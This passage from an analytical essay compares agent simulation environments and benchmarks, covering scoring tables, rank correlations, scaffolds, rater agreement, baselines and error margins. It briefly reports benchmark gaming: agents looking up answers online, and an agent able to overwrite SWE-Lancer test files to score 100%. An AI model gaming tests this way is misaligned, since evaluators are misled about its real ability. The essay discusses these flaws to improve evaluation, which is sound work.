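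Such tables are defensible because they are meant to show why a new environment was worth building. Hyun and colleagues wanted to study large teams with different abilities, so they needed columns for team size and heterogeneity, but not for hunger, which was irrelevant to their wildfire environment.

This justifies the choice of columns but not incorrect marks or unstated criteria. It also doesn't help a reader choose an environment for a different purpose. For example, most of the CREW-Wildfire table is irrelevant to someone studying how office workers share a kitchen, even if it is accurate.

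Yu and colleagues define most of their columns, so a reader can tell that Smallville's tick for needs is wrong. Hyun and colleagues add short notes to many of their marks, such as "Images" next to the tick for VirtualHome's observations. The IndoorWorld table has neither definitions nor notes, so errors in it are harder to identify.

### Adding up the ticks

Readers who skim a table may look for the row with the most ticks. The scores below imitate this method to check how reliable it is. Each tick or "heterogeneous" in the IndoorWorld table counts as one point, and each "limited" counts as half. Wu and colleagues don't add up their marks themselves.

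IndoorWorld gets the maximum of 8 points. Humanoid Agents follows with 5.5, then VirtualHome, MineLand and AdaSociety with 5 each, Smallville with 4.5, TDW-MAT and C-WAH with 4 each, and ALFWorld with 3. Second and sixth place are only one point apart, so a single mark can change the order:

| Change | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| AdaSociety counts as heterogeneous | 5 | 6 |
| MineLand's limited senses count as real-world fit | 5 | 6 |
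| Two levels are enough for fine-grained heterogeneity (Smallville) | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| VirtualHome's single activities don't count as life simulation | 5 | 4 |

The first change is well supported, since AdaSociety's carpenters and miners can't do the same things. It would put AdaSociety ahead of Humanoid Agents. But AdaSociety's ticks for needs and life simulation are doubtful too, and removing both would leave it with 4 points, behind Humanoid Agents again. Correcting only one of these marks would therefore make the table more accurate but the ranking misleading.

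The total also depends on how the columns divide up the subject. Three of the eight columns record whether an environment has several agents, whether they are heterogeneous, and whether they have fine-grained heterogeneity. Agents can't differ unless there are at least two of them, and they can't differ in fine detail unless they differ at all. ALFWorld therefore loses three points for having a single agent, while object interaction, which takes far more programming, is worth only one.

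One way to correct for this is to merge the three columns into one that is worth a single point. An environment then gets a third of a point for having several agents, two thirds if they are heterogeneous, and the full point if they have fine-grained heterogeneity. All the original marks stay the same:

| Environment | Eight columns | Agent columns merged |
|---|---|---|
| IndoorWorld | 8 | 6.0 |
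| Humanoid Agents | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| VirtualHome | 5 | 4.3 |
| MineLand | 5 | 4.3 |
| AdaSociety | 5 | 4.3 |
| Smallville | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| TDW-MAT | 4 | 3.3 |
| C-WAH | 4 | 3.3 |
| ALFWorld | 3 | 3.0 |

Humanoid Agents falls from second place to fifth, and Smallville falls behind TDW-MAT and C-WAH. Humanoid Agents and Smallville, both social simulations, had benefited most from the overlap because they get a point for heterogeneity that the task environments don't. ALFWorld is still last, by a small margin.

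IndoorWorld has full marks in every column, so it would stay first under any weighting. Only new columns could change that. For example, columns for physics and camera images would each give TDW-MAT a point and IndoorWorld none.

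## Can scores from different environments be set side by side?

A score of about 60% represents a different level of performance in VirtualHome than in ALFWorld. The agent that Choi and colleagues built solved 61.1% of new tasks in VirtualHome and 59.7% in ALFWorld. Using the same small language model, ReAct, a prompting method in which the model writes down its reasoning before it acts, solved 32.7% of the same VirtualHome tasks but only 2.9% of the ALFWorld ones.

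Agents might still rank in the same order in different environments. This can be checked for VirtualHome and ALFWorld, because three studies ran the same agents in both.

### The same agents in VirtualHome and ALFWorld

Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, used 200 VirtualHome tasks and all 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks. The agents saw only camera images and got a short message after each action, saying that it had worked or why it had failed. They had at most 20 steps in VirtualHome and 55 in ALFWorld. Seven models controlled the character directly, choosing one action at a time. In the table, *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks:

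| Model | VirtualHome | ALFWorld | Ranks | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.2% | 55.0% | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 62.5% | 26.9% | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| RoboBrain 2.0 32B | 27.0% | 9.7% | 3 and 3 | 0 |
| MiMo-Embodied 7B | 13.3% | 0.5% | 4 and 7 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.0% | 6.0% | 5 and 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 5.5% | 1.5% | 6 and 6 | 0 |
| Embodied-R1.5 8B | 0.3% | 4.0% | 7 and 5 | 4 |

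The Spearman correlation is 1 − 6 · 14/(7 · 48) = 0.75. Randomly ordering seven agents would give a correlation at least this high about 3% of the time, so the two environments probably measure some of the same abilities. The top three models keep their places, while MiMo-Embodied drops from fourth to last. In ALFWorld, 47% of its attempts ended because it kept choosing actions that the simulator couldn't carry out, compared with 10% in VirtualHome.

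Albinhassan and colleagues' own agent works differently. It first looks around and turns what it sees into a list of facts, then plans the whole task without looking again. PDDL rules block impossible actions, and a search program compares possible plans. With the three Qwen models, this agent solved 94.5% to 99.5% of the VirtualHome tasks and 90.3% to 97.8% of the ALFWorld tasks. Including these three versions raises the correlation to 0.92, although the order of the other seven agents doesn't change.

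The two environments disagree much more about why this agent works. The next table shows what happened when the researchers removed parts of the planner but kept the same model, Qwen3.5 27B, and the same facts:

| Planner | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| neither rules nor search | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| neither, but the model reasons at length first | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| rules only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
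| search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| rules and search | 99.0% | 95.5% |

The agent needs both the rules and the search in ALFWorld, but either one is enough in VirtualHome. Testing only in VirtualHome would have missed the need for both because its tasks were too easy. No successful plan there had more than eight actions, while some in ALFWorld had 30.

The researchers also apparently left out a few of the 134 ALFWorld tasks in four rows of this table. No whole number of tasks out of 134 gives the 15.4% in the first of these rows, but 20 out of 130 does, and the next three rows also fit 130. Leaving out so few tasks would not change the conclusion.

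Choi and colleagues compared eight methods, all using a model with half a billion parameters. The correlation between the methods' scores in VirtualHome and ALFWorld was 0.69 on tasks with familiar goals but rearranged objects, and about 0.75 on tasks with new goals. Their own method came first everywhere, but the gaps between methods changed a lot. On the familiar goals in VirtualHome, ReAct was slightly ahead of LM2, a model with a trained memory (54.7% against 53.6%). In ALFWorld, LM2 was ahead by about 30 points (42.6% against 12.8%).

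Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments*, found the closest agreement. Six methods' scores on familiar kinds of task had a correlation of 0.94 across environments. The only two methods that swapped ranks were 0.3 points apart in ALFWorld.

Some of this agreement may come from differences in the information the agents receive. SayCanPay, one of Jang and colleagues' six methods, gets information from the environment about which actions are possible. It came second in VirtualHome and third in ALFWorld. Albinhassan and colleagues' agent receives the goal in symbolic form as well as in plain English. An agent with extra information like this can rank high in both environments without being better at household tasks.

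### Sets of three or more environments

If two household simulators agree on a ranking, less similar environments may not. Holt, Pouplin and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, tested seven agents in ALFWorld and two small text games. In FrozenLake, the agent has to cross a four-by-four grid without falling into holes that it can't see. In CrafterMini, it collects materials and makes tools until it has an iron pickaxe. Each agent had 300 steps per environment and started over whenever an attempt ended. The table shows the total reward, with ALFWorld averaged over three tasks:

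| Agent | ALFWorld | FrozenLake | CrafterMini |
|---|---|---|---|
| LWM-Planner (learned facts and search) | 21.2 | 31.8 | 150.3 |
| ReAct | 12.6 | −265.2 | 92.0 |
| RAP (search with stored attempts) | 12.5 | −83.3 | 0.8 |
| Reflexion (lessons from earlier attempts) | 11.1 | −61.1 | 87.2 |
| ReAct with learned facts | 10.3 | 20.2 | 149.7 |
| Tree-of-Thought (search only) | 3.0 | −56.2 | 51.4 |
| Random actions | 0.0 | −80.0 | −289.0 |

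The squared rank differences between ALFWorld and FrozenLake add up to 56, so the rank correlation across the seven agents is 1 − 6 · 56/(7 · 48) = 0. LWM-Planner, the researchers' own agent, is first in both, but overall, an agent's rank in ALFWorld doesn't help predict its rank in FrozenLake.

ReAct remembers nothing from earlier attempts, which hurts it more in FrozenLake than in ALFWorld. In FrozenLake, it keeps walking into the same holes and loses a point each time. It does even worse than random actions, which sometimes lead elsewhere. In ALFWorld, there is no penalty for failing, and the agent can find its way by reading the descriptions.

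The same formula can be applied to the other published scores:

| Study | What is compared | Agents | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albinhassan and colleagues | VirtualHome and ALFWorld, models in direct control | 7 | 0.75 |
| Choi and colleagues | VirtualHome and ALFWorld | 8 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
| Jang and colleagues | VirtualHome and ALFWorld | 6 | 0.94 |
| Jang and colleagues | VirtualHome and RLBench | 6 | 1.00 |
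| Choi and colleagues | three planning games | 9 | 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Holt and colleagues | ALFWorld and CrafterMini | 7 | 0.64 |
| Holt and colleagues | ALFWorld and FrozenLake | 7 | 0.00 |
| Holt and colleagues | three single tasks in ALFWorld | 7 | 0.71 to 0.89 |

RLBench simulates a robot arm at a table, so its perfect agreement with VirtualHome is surprising. Jang and colleagues adapted it to accept commands such as "pick" and "pour", which makes it more like the household environments than robot-arm simulations usually are. The agreement covers only familiar kinds of task. On new kinds, a fine-tuned model scored higher than LLM-Planner, a prompting method, in both household environments. In RLBench it scored slightly lower (15.6% against 19.8%), but this difference is within the margin of error.

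Scores on the three planning games correlate almost perfectly, probably because the games share one software package and one input format. In all three, methods that trained the model did much better than methods that only prompted it, and that gap alone produces a high correlation. One of the games is called Minecraft, but it is a small symbolic puzzle with little in common with MineLand.

The last row shows that two single tasks within ALFWorld can rank the same agents about as differently as ALFWorld and VirtualHome do. ReAct with learned facts, for example, came third of seven on one task and fifth on the other two. So when two environments rank agents differently, the cause may be the particular tasks in each test rather than the environments themselves.

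### Several tests called ALFWorld

Even two scores from ALFWorld may not be comparable, because researchers set it up in different ways:

| Study | What the agent observes | Help with actions | Solved examples | Steps and tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ReAct* (2022) | text | only what the examples show | yes, with written reasoning | 134 unseen tasks |
| Choi and colleagues | PDDL facts | PDDL rules for actions | three for prompted agents; 549 training tasks for trained ones | 1,509 seen and 1,369 unseen tasks |
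| Albinhassan and colleagues | camera images | error messages, no list of possible actions | none | 55 steps; 134 unseen tasks |
| Jang and colleagues | text | ten command templates | depends on the method | apparently 50 steps; 1,304 tasks in total |
| Holt and colleagues | text | list of admissible actions, and advice | yes | 300 steps, repeating one task; three tasks in the main comparison |

Jang and colleagues may have limited their agents to 50 steps, since their weakest agent solved 2% of the tasks and averaged 49.7 steps.

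The word "unseen" also has at least three meanings in these papers. Shridhar and colleagues use it for 134 tasks in new rooms, and Albinhassan and colleagues use the same tasks. For Choi and colleagues, an unseen task has a goal that didn't occur in training. Jang and colleagues hold back two of the six task types and one of the four room types. An agent could do well on unseen tasks in the first sense without solving a new kind of problem.

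Holt and colleagues give an agent one point each time it completes the task, after which it starts the same task again, so their scores are counts rather than percentages. ReAct's average of 12.6 means it finished the task about once every 24 steps. An agent that solves every task slowly would have a perfect success rate in the other studies but a low score in this one.

Small differences in the prompt can matter too. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* uses an ALFWorld prompt that tells the agent to use "move" because "put" isn't supported. Jang and colleagues' prompt includes "put" but not "move". An agent that learned one version's commands could fail in the other by using the wrong command, even if it planned well.

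The command list in *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) has a more serious problem. It leaves out "cool", though it includes "slice", which no ALFWorld task requires. The prompt requires the agent to choose from this list, and 21 of the 134 unseen tasks involve cooling. An agent that followed the prompt exactly could therefore solve at most 84% of the unseen tasks, unless the solved examples showed it the missing command.

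### One model, different prompts and scaffolds

The original *ReAct* experiment shows how much the examples in a prompt can affect scores. Google's PaLM 540B model solved 71% of the tasks with the best of six prompts and 48% with the worst. The prompts differed only in which solved examples they contained and in what order. Without written reasoning, the model's best score was 45%.

Switching between two models changed the score by 7.5 points, compared with 23 points for changing the examples. According to *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024), ReAct solved 70.9% of tasks with PaLM 540B and 78.4% with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.

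ReAct's examples are also unusually helpful because they match the type of task, so an agent that has to heat something sees how another agent did it. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) found that ReAct's benefits depend on such hand-picked examples, which someone has to write for every kind of problem. The paper also questions whether the written reasoning shows any new ability to reason.

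Choi and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their version of ReAct looks up the three most relevant solved tasks and adds them to the prompt. It solved 46.3% of the ALFWorld tasks it had examples for, 12.8% of tasks with the same goals but moved objects, and 2.9% of tasks with new goals. The model may have been copying the examples more than planning. But it had only half a billion parameters, about a thousandth as many as PaLM, so larger models may copy less.

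Two studies can also use the same name for different methods. Reflexion normally has the model write down what it learned from a failure. Choi and colleagues instead stopped the model from generating the failed action again, so their Reflexion scores are little evidence of how well the usual version works.

The scaffold still matters with newer models. In the planner table above, Qwen3.5 27B's ALFWorld score rose from 15.4% to 95.5% when only the scaffold changed, while reasoning at length barely helped. The scaffold can also hide differences between models. The largest Qwen model scored 25 points higher than the smallest in ALFWorld when the models controlled the character directly, but only five points higher with the full planner.

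Stronger models seem to need less help. The automatic scaffold improvements in *HarnessX*, for example, helped a small model much more than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but that may be because a stronger model usually has less room to improve. A direct test would give a current model the 134 unseen tasks three times, once with matching examples, once with examples of the wrong type, and once with no examples. If all three scores were about the same, the criticism of ReAct would no longer apply to that model.

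### Why Smallville has no place in these comparisons

None of these correlations includes Smallville, Humanoid Agents or a similar world, because these worlds have no common score. For example, an average rank from Smallville's interviews can't be compared directly with the hours that characters in Humanoid Agents spent on their needs.

Scores in different units can still be compared with a rank correlation, which needs only the order of the same agents in each environment. For example, other researchers could run Smallville's full and reduced scaffolds in a second town, have people rank them as Park and colleagues did, and compare the two orders.

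ReAct comes closest to linking the two families because researchers have tested it in both ALFWorld and D2A's simulated house. But a correlation needs several agents, so the other agents compared with D2A would also have to be tested in ALFWorld.

Counts of events, such as how many agents heard about Smallville's Valentine's Day party, are harder to turn into a ranking. A town where more agents hear the news isn't necessarily more realistic. The town's layout would also affect the count, since agents meet more often in a town with one café than in a town with five.

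## What would a fair comparison require?

A fair comparison needs one protocol for marking features and another for comparing agents' scores. The two proposed below draw on published checklists for AI tests.

### Marking features

Graded levels with written definitions would be more informative than ticks. Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, rated 24 AI benchmarks on 46 criteria. A benchmark gets 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 if its developers only mention the issue, and 0 otherwise. Environments could have three levels on each axis:

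| Axis | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object interaction | agents only talk about objects | actions change objects | these changes limit what agents can do next |
| Differences among agents | none | only in the text of the prompt | the environment enforces them |
| Needs | none | fall over time, and actions restore them | neglecting them also has physical consequences |
| Daily life | none | single activities or part of a day | a full day or longer |
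| Task evaluation | no assigned task | people or models judge the result | a program checks the result |
| Realistic behaviour | no evidence | opinions of experts | comparison with records of real people |
| Scores that predict real performance | no evidence | comparison with a more detailed simulator | tests of the same agents in reality |

Scarcity and physics each need their own yes-or-no entry.

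Raters should name the exact version and settings they examined, since differences between versions of VirtualHome probably caused one of the conflicts between published tables. They should also work with a frozen copy of the environment. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a test of computer use, which made one agent's score on the browser tasks 28 percentage points too low.

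Raters should gather their evidence by running the code. To check for needs, a rater could leave an agent idle for a simulated day and record its variables. If one falls, the rater could have the agent eat or rest and see whether that variable recovers. Smallville would fail this test, and MineLand might fail it at its default difficulty. To check for differences among agents, the rater could put each agent in the same state, issue the same command and compare the results. To check object interaction, the rater could compare the admissible actions before and after an agent opens a fridge.

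A fair comparison should also test whether environments labeled "multi-agent" involve social interaction. In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2018) stress that the mere presence of other agents doesn't make a setting social. Two of the properties they formalize, action dependency and reward dependency, concern whether other agents affect an agent's actions and the rewards it receives. In TDW-MAT, a rater could replace one agent with an idle one. If the other agent behaves exactly as before, the two were working independently.

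### Do two raters agree?

Two people should rate every environment independently and publish their rate of agreement from before they discussed their differences. In *BetterBench*, at least two authors reviewed each benchmark and then agreed on a final score. This process probably catches mistakes, but the agreed score alone doesn't show how clear the criteria were.

The percentage of matching marks is misleading because raters sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

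κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases in which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected if each rater gave the same number of ticks as before but placed them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose rater A gives the same marks for needs as the IndoorWorld table, which has ticks for four of the nine environments. Rater B gives the same marks except for a cross for AdaSociety. They agree on eight of nine, so *p*ₒ is 0.89. The probability that both give a tick by chance is 4/9 · 3/9, and the probability that both give a cross is 5/9 · 6/9, so *p*ₑ is 42/81, or 0.52. Kappa is then (0.89 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.77.

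The same calculation applies to two other columns. For life simulation, rater B gives crosses to VirtualHome and AdaSociety, which have ticks in the table. For fine-grained heterogeneity, rater A gives a tick only to IndoorWorld, and rater B only to AdaSociety.

| Column | Ticks from A | Ticks from B | Same mark | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | 4 | 3 | 8 of 9 | 0.77 |
| Life simulation | 6 | 4 | 7 of 9 | 0.57 |
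| Fine-grained heterogeneity | 1 | 1 | 7 of 9 | −0.13 |

The raters agree on seven environments in each of the last two rows, but their agreement on heterogeneity isn't meaningful. They agree only that most environments lack it, and random marks would match slightly more often.

Nine environments are too few to estimate kappa precisely, since changing one mark would raise the value for needs from 0.77 to 1. With three levels instead of ticks, weighted kappa can count a disagreement between 0 and 2 more heavily than one between 0 and 1.

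Even experts often disagree on such questions. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Two reviewers independently assessed each of 46 randomly chosen papers, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a variant of kappa that treats all answers as equally likely by chance. On a question with two possible answers, that would mean agreeing about 76% of the time. If one team fills in a comparison table alone, a second team would probably change quite a few of the marks.

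Raters can also agree and both be wrong. For example, two raters who both count scheduled meals as needs would give Smallville the same incorrect mark. The 2026 paper *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* distinguishes between a scoring method's reliability, or how consistent its measurements are, and its construct validity, or whether it measures what it is supposed to measure.

Developers should see their environments' marks and have a chance to reply. Huang and colleagues, for example, could point out that AdaSociety's inventory limits prevent some agents from picking up coal. Reuel and colleagues accept corrections through their website. Developers want their environments to look good, so they should have to support each correction with code that the raters can run.

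The comparison should score each environment separately on each criterion, without adding the scores into a total. Going by its published description, IndoorWorld would get 2 each for object interaction, differences among agents and task evaluation, at least 1 for needs, 1 for daily life and realistic behaviour, and 0 for predicting real performance. These scores are more useful than ticks for the criteria it meets because they show where IndoorWorld still needs work. Reuel and colleagues do average their criteria, weighting them equally, but acknowledge that developers could raise their average by meeting the easy ones.

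### Giving agents the same test

A fair comparison of scores starts with running the same model and the same scaffold in every environment. A small adapter can translate observations and commands while the prompts, memory and planning routine stay the same. Even within one benchmark, researchers rarely test different models with the same scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) examined nine agent benchmarks and found only two that anyone had run with the same scaffold on at least four of the models in its study.

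A shared scaffold may suit one model better than another. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) tested ten models with seven scaffolds on 274 work tasks. The choice of scaffold changed the average score by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and by 39.2 points for the tenth, Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen scored higher than Kimi-K3 with the scaffold Claude Code (61.7 against 60.0) but lower with OpenCode (65.1 against 69.5). Each combination ran only once, so the 1.7-point gap with Claude Code may be due to chance. It would be safer to use at least two scaffolds and check whether the conclusions hold for each.

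The agents also need the same kind of information and commands, which often differ even between studies that use ALFWorld. If one environment lists the admissible actions, the other should too. Differences in how much each command does are harder to remove. Researchers can combine low-level moves into commands such as "heat", but then the results no longer show whether an agent can operate a microwave.

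Steps differ in size between environments, so a fair comparison could allow agents three times as many steps as an expert needs. An expert needs seven commands for the hot-potato task in ALFWorld's text version and about forty moves in 3D, so the limits would be 21 and about 120. The token budget can be the same in every environment. Limiting turns alone isn't enough. Yao and colleagues allowed every agent 150 turns, but with GPT-5.6 Sol, the Nanobot scaffold cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw and scored lower (66.5 against 73.1).

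A model's name doesn't fully identify it. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without notice and keep its name. They also found that more reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. Researchers should therefore record the date and the reasoning setting, and test the model in all environments within a short period.

If an environment has several agents, every agent being compared should also work with the same set of partners. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that an agent's social performance depends mostly on the abilities of the other agents. For example, an agent that does well in C-WAH with a strong partner may do badly with a weak one.

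Complete logs let others check whether a comparison is fair. Kapoor and colleagues published logs of 21,730 runs and used a language model to search some of them. They found that some agents had looked up the benchmark's answers online and that a data leak had invalidated all results from one scaffold. In a household environment, readers could use the logs to see whether an agent found the soap by opening cupboards or because the first observation listed its location.

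### Random and expert baselines

τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, shows why scores need a lower reference point. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are impossible on purpose, and the agent passes if it leaves the bookings unchanged. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, more than an agent based on GPT-4o.

A simple correction has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

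normalized score = (score − random) / (best possible − random).

An agent that does no better than random gets 0, and a perfect one gets 1. If the best possible score in IndoorWorld's event-preparation task is 100%, GPT-4o gets

(79.3 − 1.2) / (100 − 1.2) ≈ 0.79 for objects and (84.7 − 23.1) / (100 − 23.1) ≈ 0.80 for attributes.

The gap of 5.4 points between its raw scores nearly disappears. The other two models' scores don't come together as closely:

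| Model | Raw, objects | Raw, attributes | Normalized, objects | Normalized, attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 84.7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.8 | 74.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55.2 | 67.8 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Some of the remaining gap comes from objects that the agents got only partly right. On the podium and its equipment, Wu and colleagues report that Llama 3.3 had raw scores of 33.3 for objects and 73.3 for attributes, while random agents scored 0 and 30.0. The normalized scores are 0.33 and 0.62, so Llama 3.3 did much more than random agents but often left something unfinished.

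Both the upper and lower reference points can be wrong. Six agents may be unable to finish everything in one simulated hour, however well they work together. If the best possible object score were 90%, GPT-4o's normalized score would be 0.88. Running an expert program would help show what score is achievable. Yao and colleagues ran a reference solution for each of their tasks and confirmed that it received full credit. Random agents can do damage, such as carrying clean plates out of the event area, so an agent that does nothing may score higher. Researchers should test both kinds of agent and use the higher score as the lower reference point.

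Normalizing scores doesn't make tasks equally difficult. A score of 0.8 means that an agent got four fifths of the way from random to perfect performance, but the last fifth could be easy in one environment and nearly impossible in another.

### Margins of error

Suppose an agent solves 130 of the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, or 97%. With independent tasks, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 · √(0.97 · 0.03 / 134) ≈ 0.029,

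or about 3 percentage points. This formula is rough near 100%. A more accurate one, the Wilson interval, gives a range from 92.6% to 98.8%. To distinguish reliably between success rates of 97% and 98.7%, the two top ALFWorld scores mentioned earlier, researchers would need well over 500 tasks per agent if each agent had its own set. Testing both agents on the same tasks can reduce this number. But because the 134 tasks share only four rooms, the true margin may be larger.

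An agent's score also changes when it repeats the same tasks. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on 500 tasks. The best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the agent and settings. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation. Repeated runs reduce this uncertainty but don't add new tasks.

Repeated runs can also show how consistent an agent is. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on average. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. The 52.9% figure matters if someone can pick the best attempt. For a robot that handles plates, the 15.5% figure is more important, because a later success doesn't repair plates broken in earlier attempts.

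Scores can vary because of the agent, the environment, an ambiguous task or the scorer. Most benchmarks don't measure these sources separately, according to *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). NIST, the US standards agency, describes statistical models that can separate some of them and estimate how hard each task is. Simpler methods would still be an improvement, since Bean and colleagues found that only 16% of the benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests.

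### Does a score measure what it names?

A precise score can still measure the wrong thing. Zhu and colleagues examined ten popular agent benchmarks, checking whether solving a task requires the ability being tested and whether a passing score means the agent solved the task. Seven had flaws on the first point and seven on the second. In SWE-Lancer, a programming test, an agent could overwrite the test files and score 100% without solving any tasks. MineLand's agents also write code, so its scoring program should run where their code can't access it.

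Comparing several tests can also help. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that tests of the same ability should give similar results, while tests of different abilities should agree less. If C-WAH and TDW-MAT both measure cooperation, their agent rankings should be closer to each other than to the ranking from ALFWorld, where agents have no partner. If all three rankings agree equally, the cooperation scores may mostly reflect the model's general capability.

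*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds the question of whether a test covers the whole ability or only the part that is easy to score. All six task types in ALFWorld consist of finding an object and doing one or two things with it. A high score is therefore evidence of skill at fetching and placing objects, but not at most other housework.

### Switching one feature on and off

If agents get less work done in IndoorWorld than in another environment, the cause might be hunger, the tasks, the commands or the number of agents. Comparing whole environments changes all of these at once. To find out whether one feature matters, researchers should switch it on and off in a single environment, as Yu and colleagues did with needs in MineLand.

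Marcu compared teams with different mixes of agents in a grid-based search-and-rescue world. In the baseline, all agents had medium vision, strength and medical skill. Other versions used specialists, who were better at one thing and worse at another, or agents with different prompting strategies, or both. Total ability was the same in every version, so a mixed team didn't have an advantage just because its members were more capable overall.

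Teams of two identical agents rescued 33.3% of the victims, and teams that differed in both ways rescued 51.2%. But each version ran only six times, with standard deviations of 26.2 and 19.9 points. The difference of 17.9 points has a margin of error of about 30 points, so it could easily be due to chance. About 27 runs per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The advantage disappeared with a larger model, and Marcu describes the results as trends rather than established effects.

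The task also has to be suitably difficult. On a harder map, some rescues required two agents to be in the same square at once, and no version of the two-agent team averaged more than 1.2%. When nearly every attempt fails, switching a feature on can't make a visible difference. A short pilot could find a task that agents complete about half the time.

Features can also affect each other, so researchers should test them in combination. Suppose agents in IndoorWorld complete the following share of their work (invented numbers):

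| | Unlimited food | Limited food |
|---|---|---|
| Needs off | 80% | 80% |
| Needs on | 75% | 60% |

Switching needs on lowers the score by 5 points when food is unlimited but by 20 when it is limited. Someone who varied the food supply only with needs off would wrongly conclude that it doesn't affect the score.

Testing every combination of agent needs, agent differences and object limits, each present or absent, takes eight versions, or 216 runs at 27 runs per version. Kapoor and colleagues paid a little under $2 per run on average, so this would be affordable even if runs with six agents cost several times as much.

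Switching needs off also removes text from the prompt, which could change behaviour by itself. A control version could replace hunger with an irrelevant value that falls at the same rate, such as a printer's ink level. The outcome measured also has to suit the feature being tested. Agents with needs may get less work done because they stop to eat, which doesn't make the simulation worse. Meal timing would be a better measure for needs, and the number of requests for help a better one for differences among agents.

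### Choosing an environment for a purpose

Researchers have to choose an environment, so it helps to compare them even when they were built for different purposes. But those different purposes are a good argument against a single ranking. ALFWorld, for example, wasn't designed to simulate hunger, so leaving it out isn't a defect. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that even their detailed ratings can't show whether a benchmark suits a particular use.

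It makes more sense to start with the purpose. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces draft guidance from January 2026, likewise puts defining objectives and selecting benchmarks before running any tests. A user can then rule out environments that lack something essential and compare the profiles of the others:

| User | Essential | Less important | Reasonable choice |
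|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics planner | object limits, physics, camera images | needs, daily life | ALFWorld's 3D version for chores, TDW-MAT for two robots |
| Social scientist studying how news spreads | several agents, conversation, limited knowledge | physics, tasks with a fixed goal | Smallville, or MineLand for larger groups |
| Architect | adjustable layout, needs, scarce supplies | low-level movement | IndoorWorld |

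The planner should avoid ALFWorld's text version if the robot has to find objects by sight, and should check results from the 3D version on a real robot.

The social scientist's choice depends on the research question. AdaSociety would be better than Smallville for studying how agents bargain over resources, because its rewards show who gained from a deal, though not who was generous. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo similarly distinguish agents that perform well among others from agents that are merely sociable.

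IndoorWorld suits the architect best of the nine, but the evidence for its realism consists of opinions. The architect should also consider programs outside the nine, such as older simulators of building occupants that follow fixed rules. Wu and colleagues consider these less flexible and realistic than language models, and don't include any in their main table. But for predicting a queue in a cafeteria, a few rules based on real measurements might work better than a language model. The architect could test both kinds of program on an existing building.
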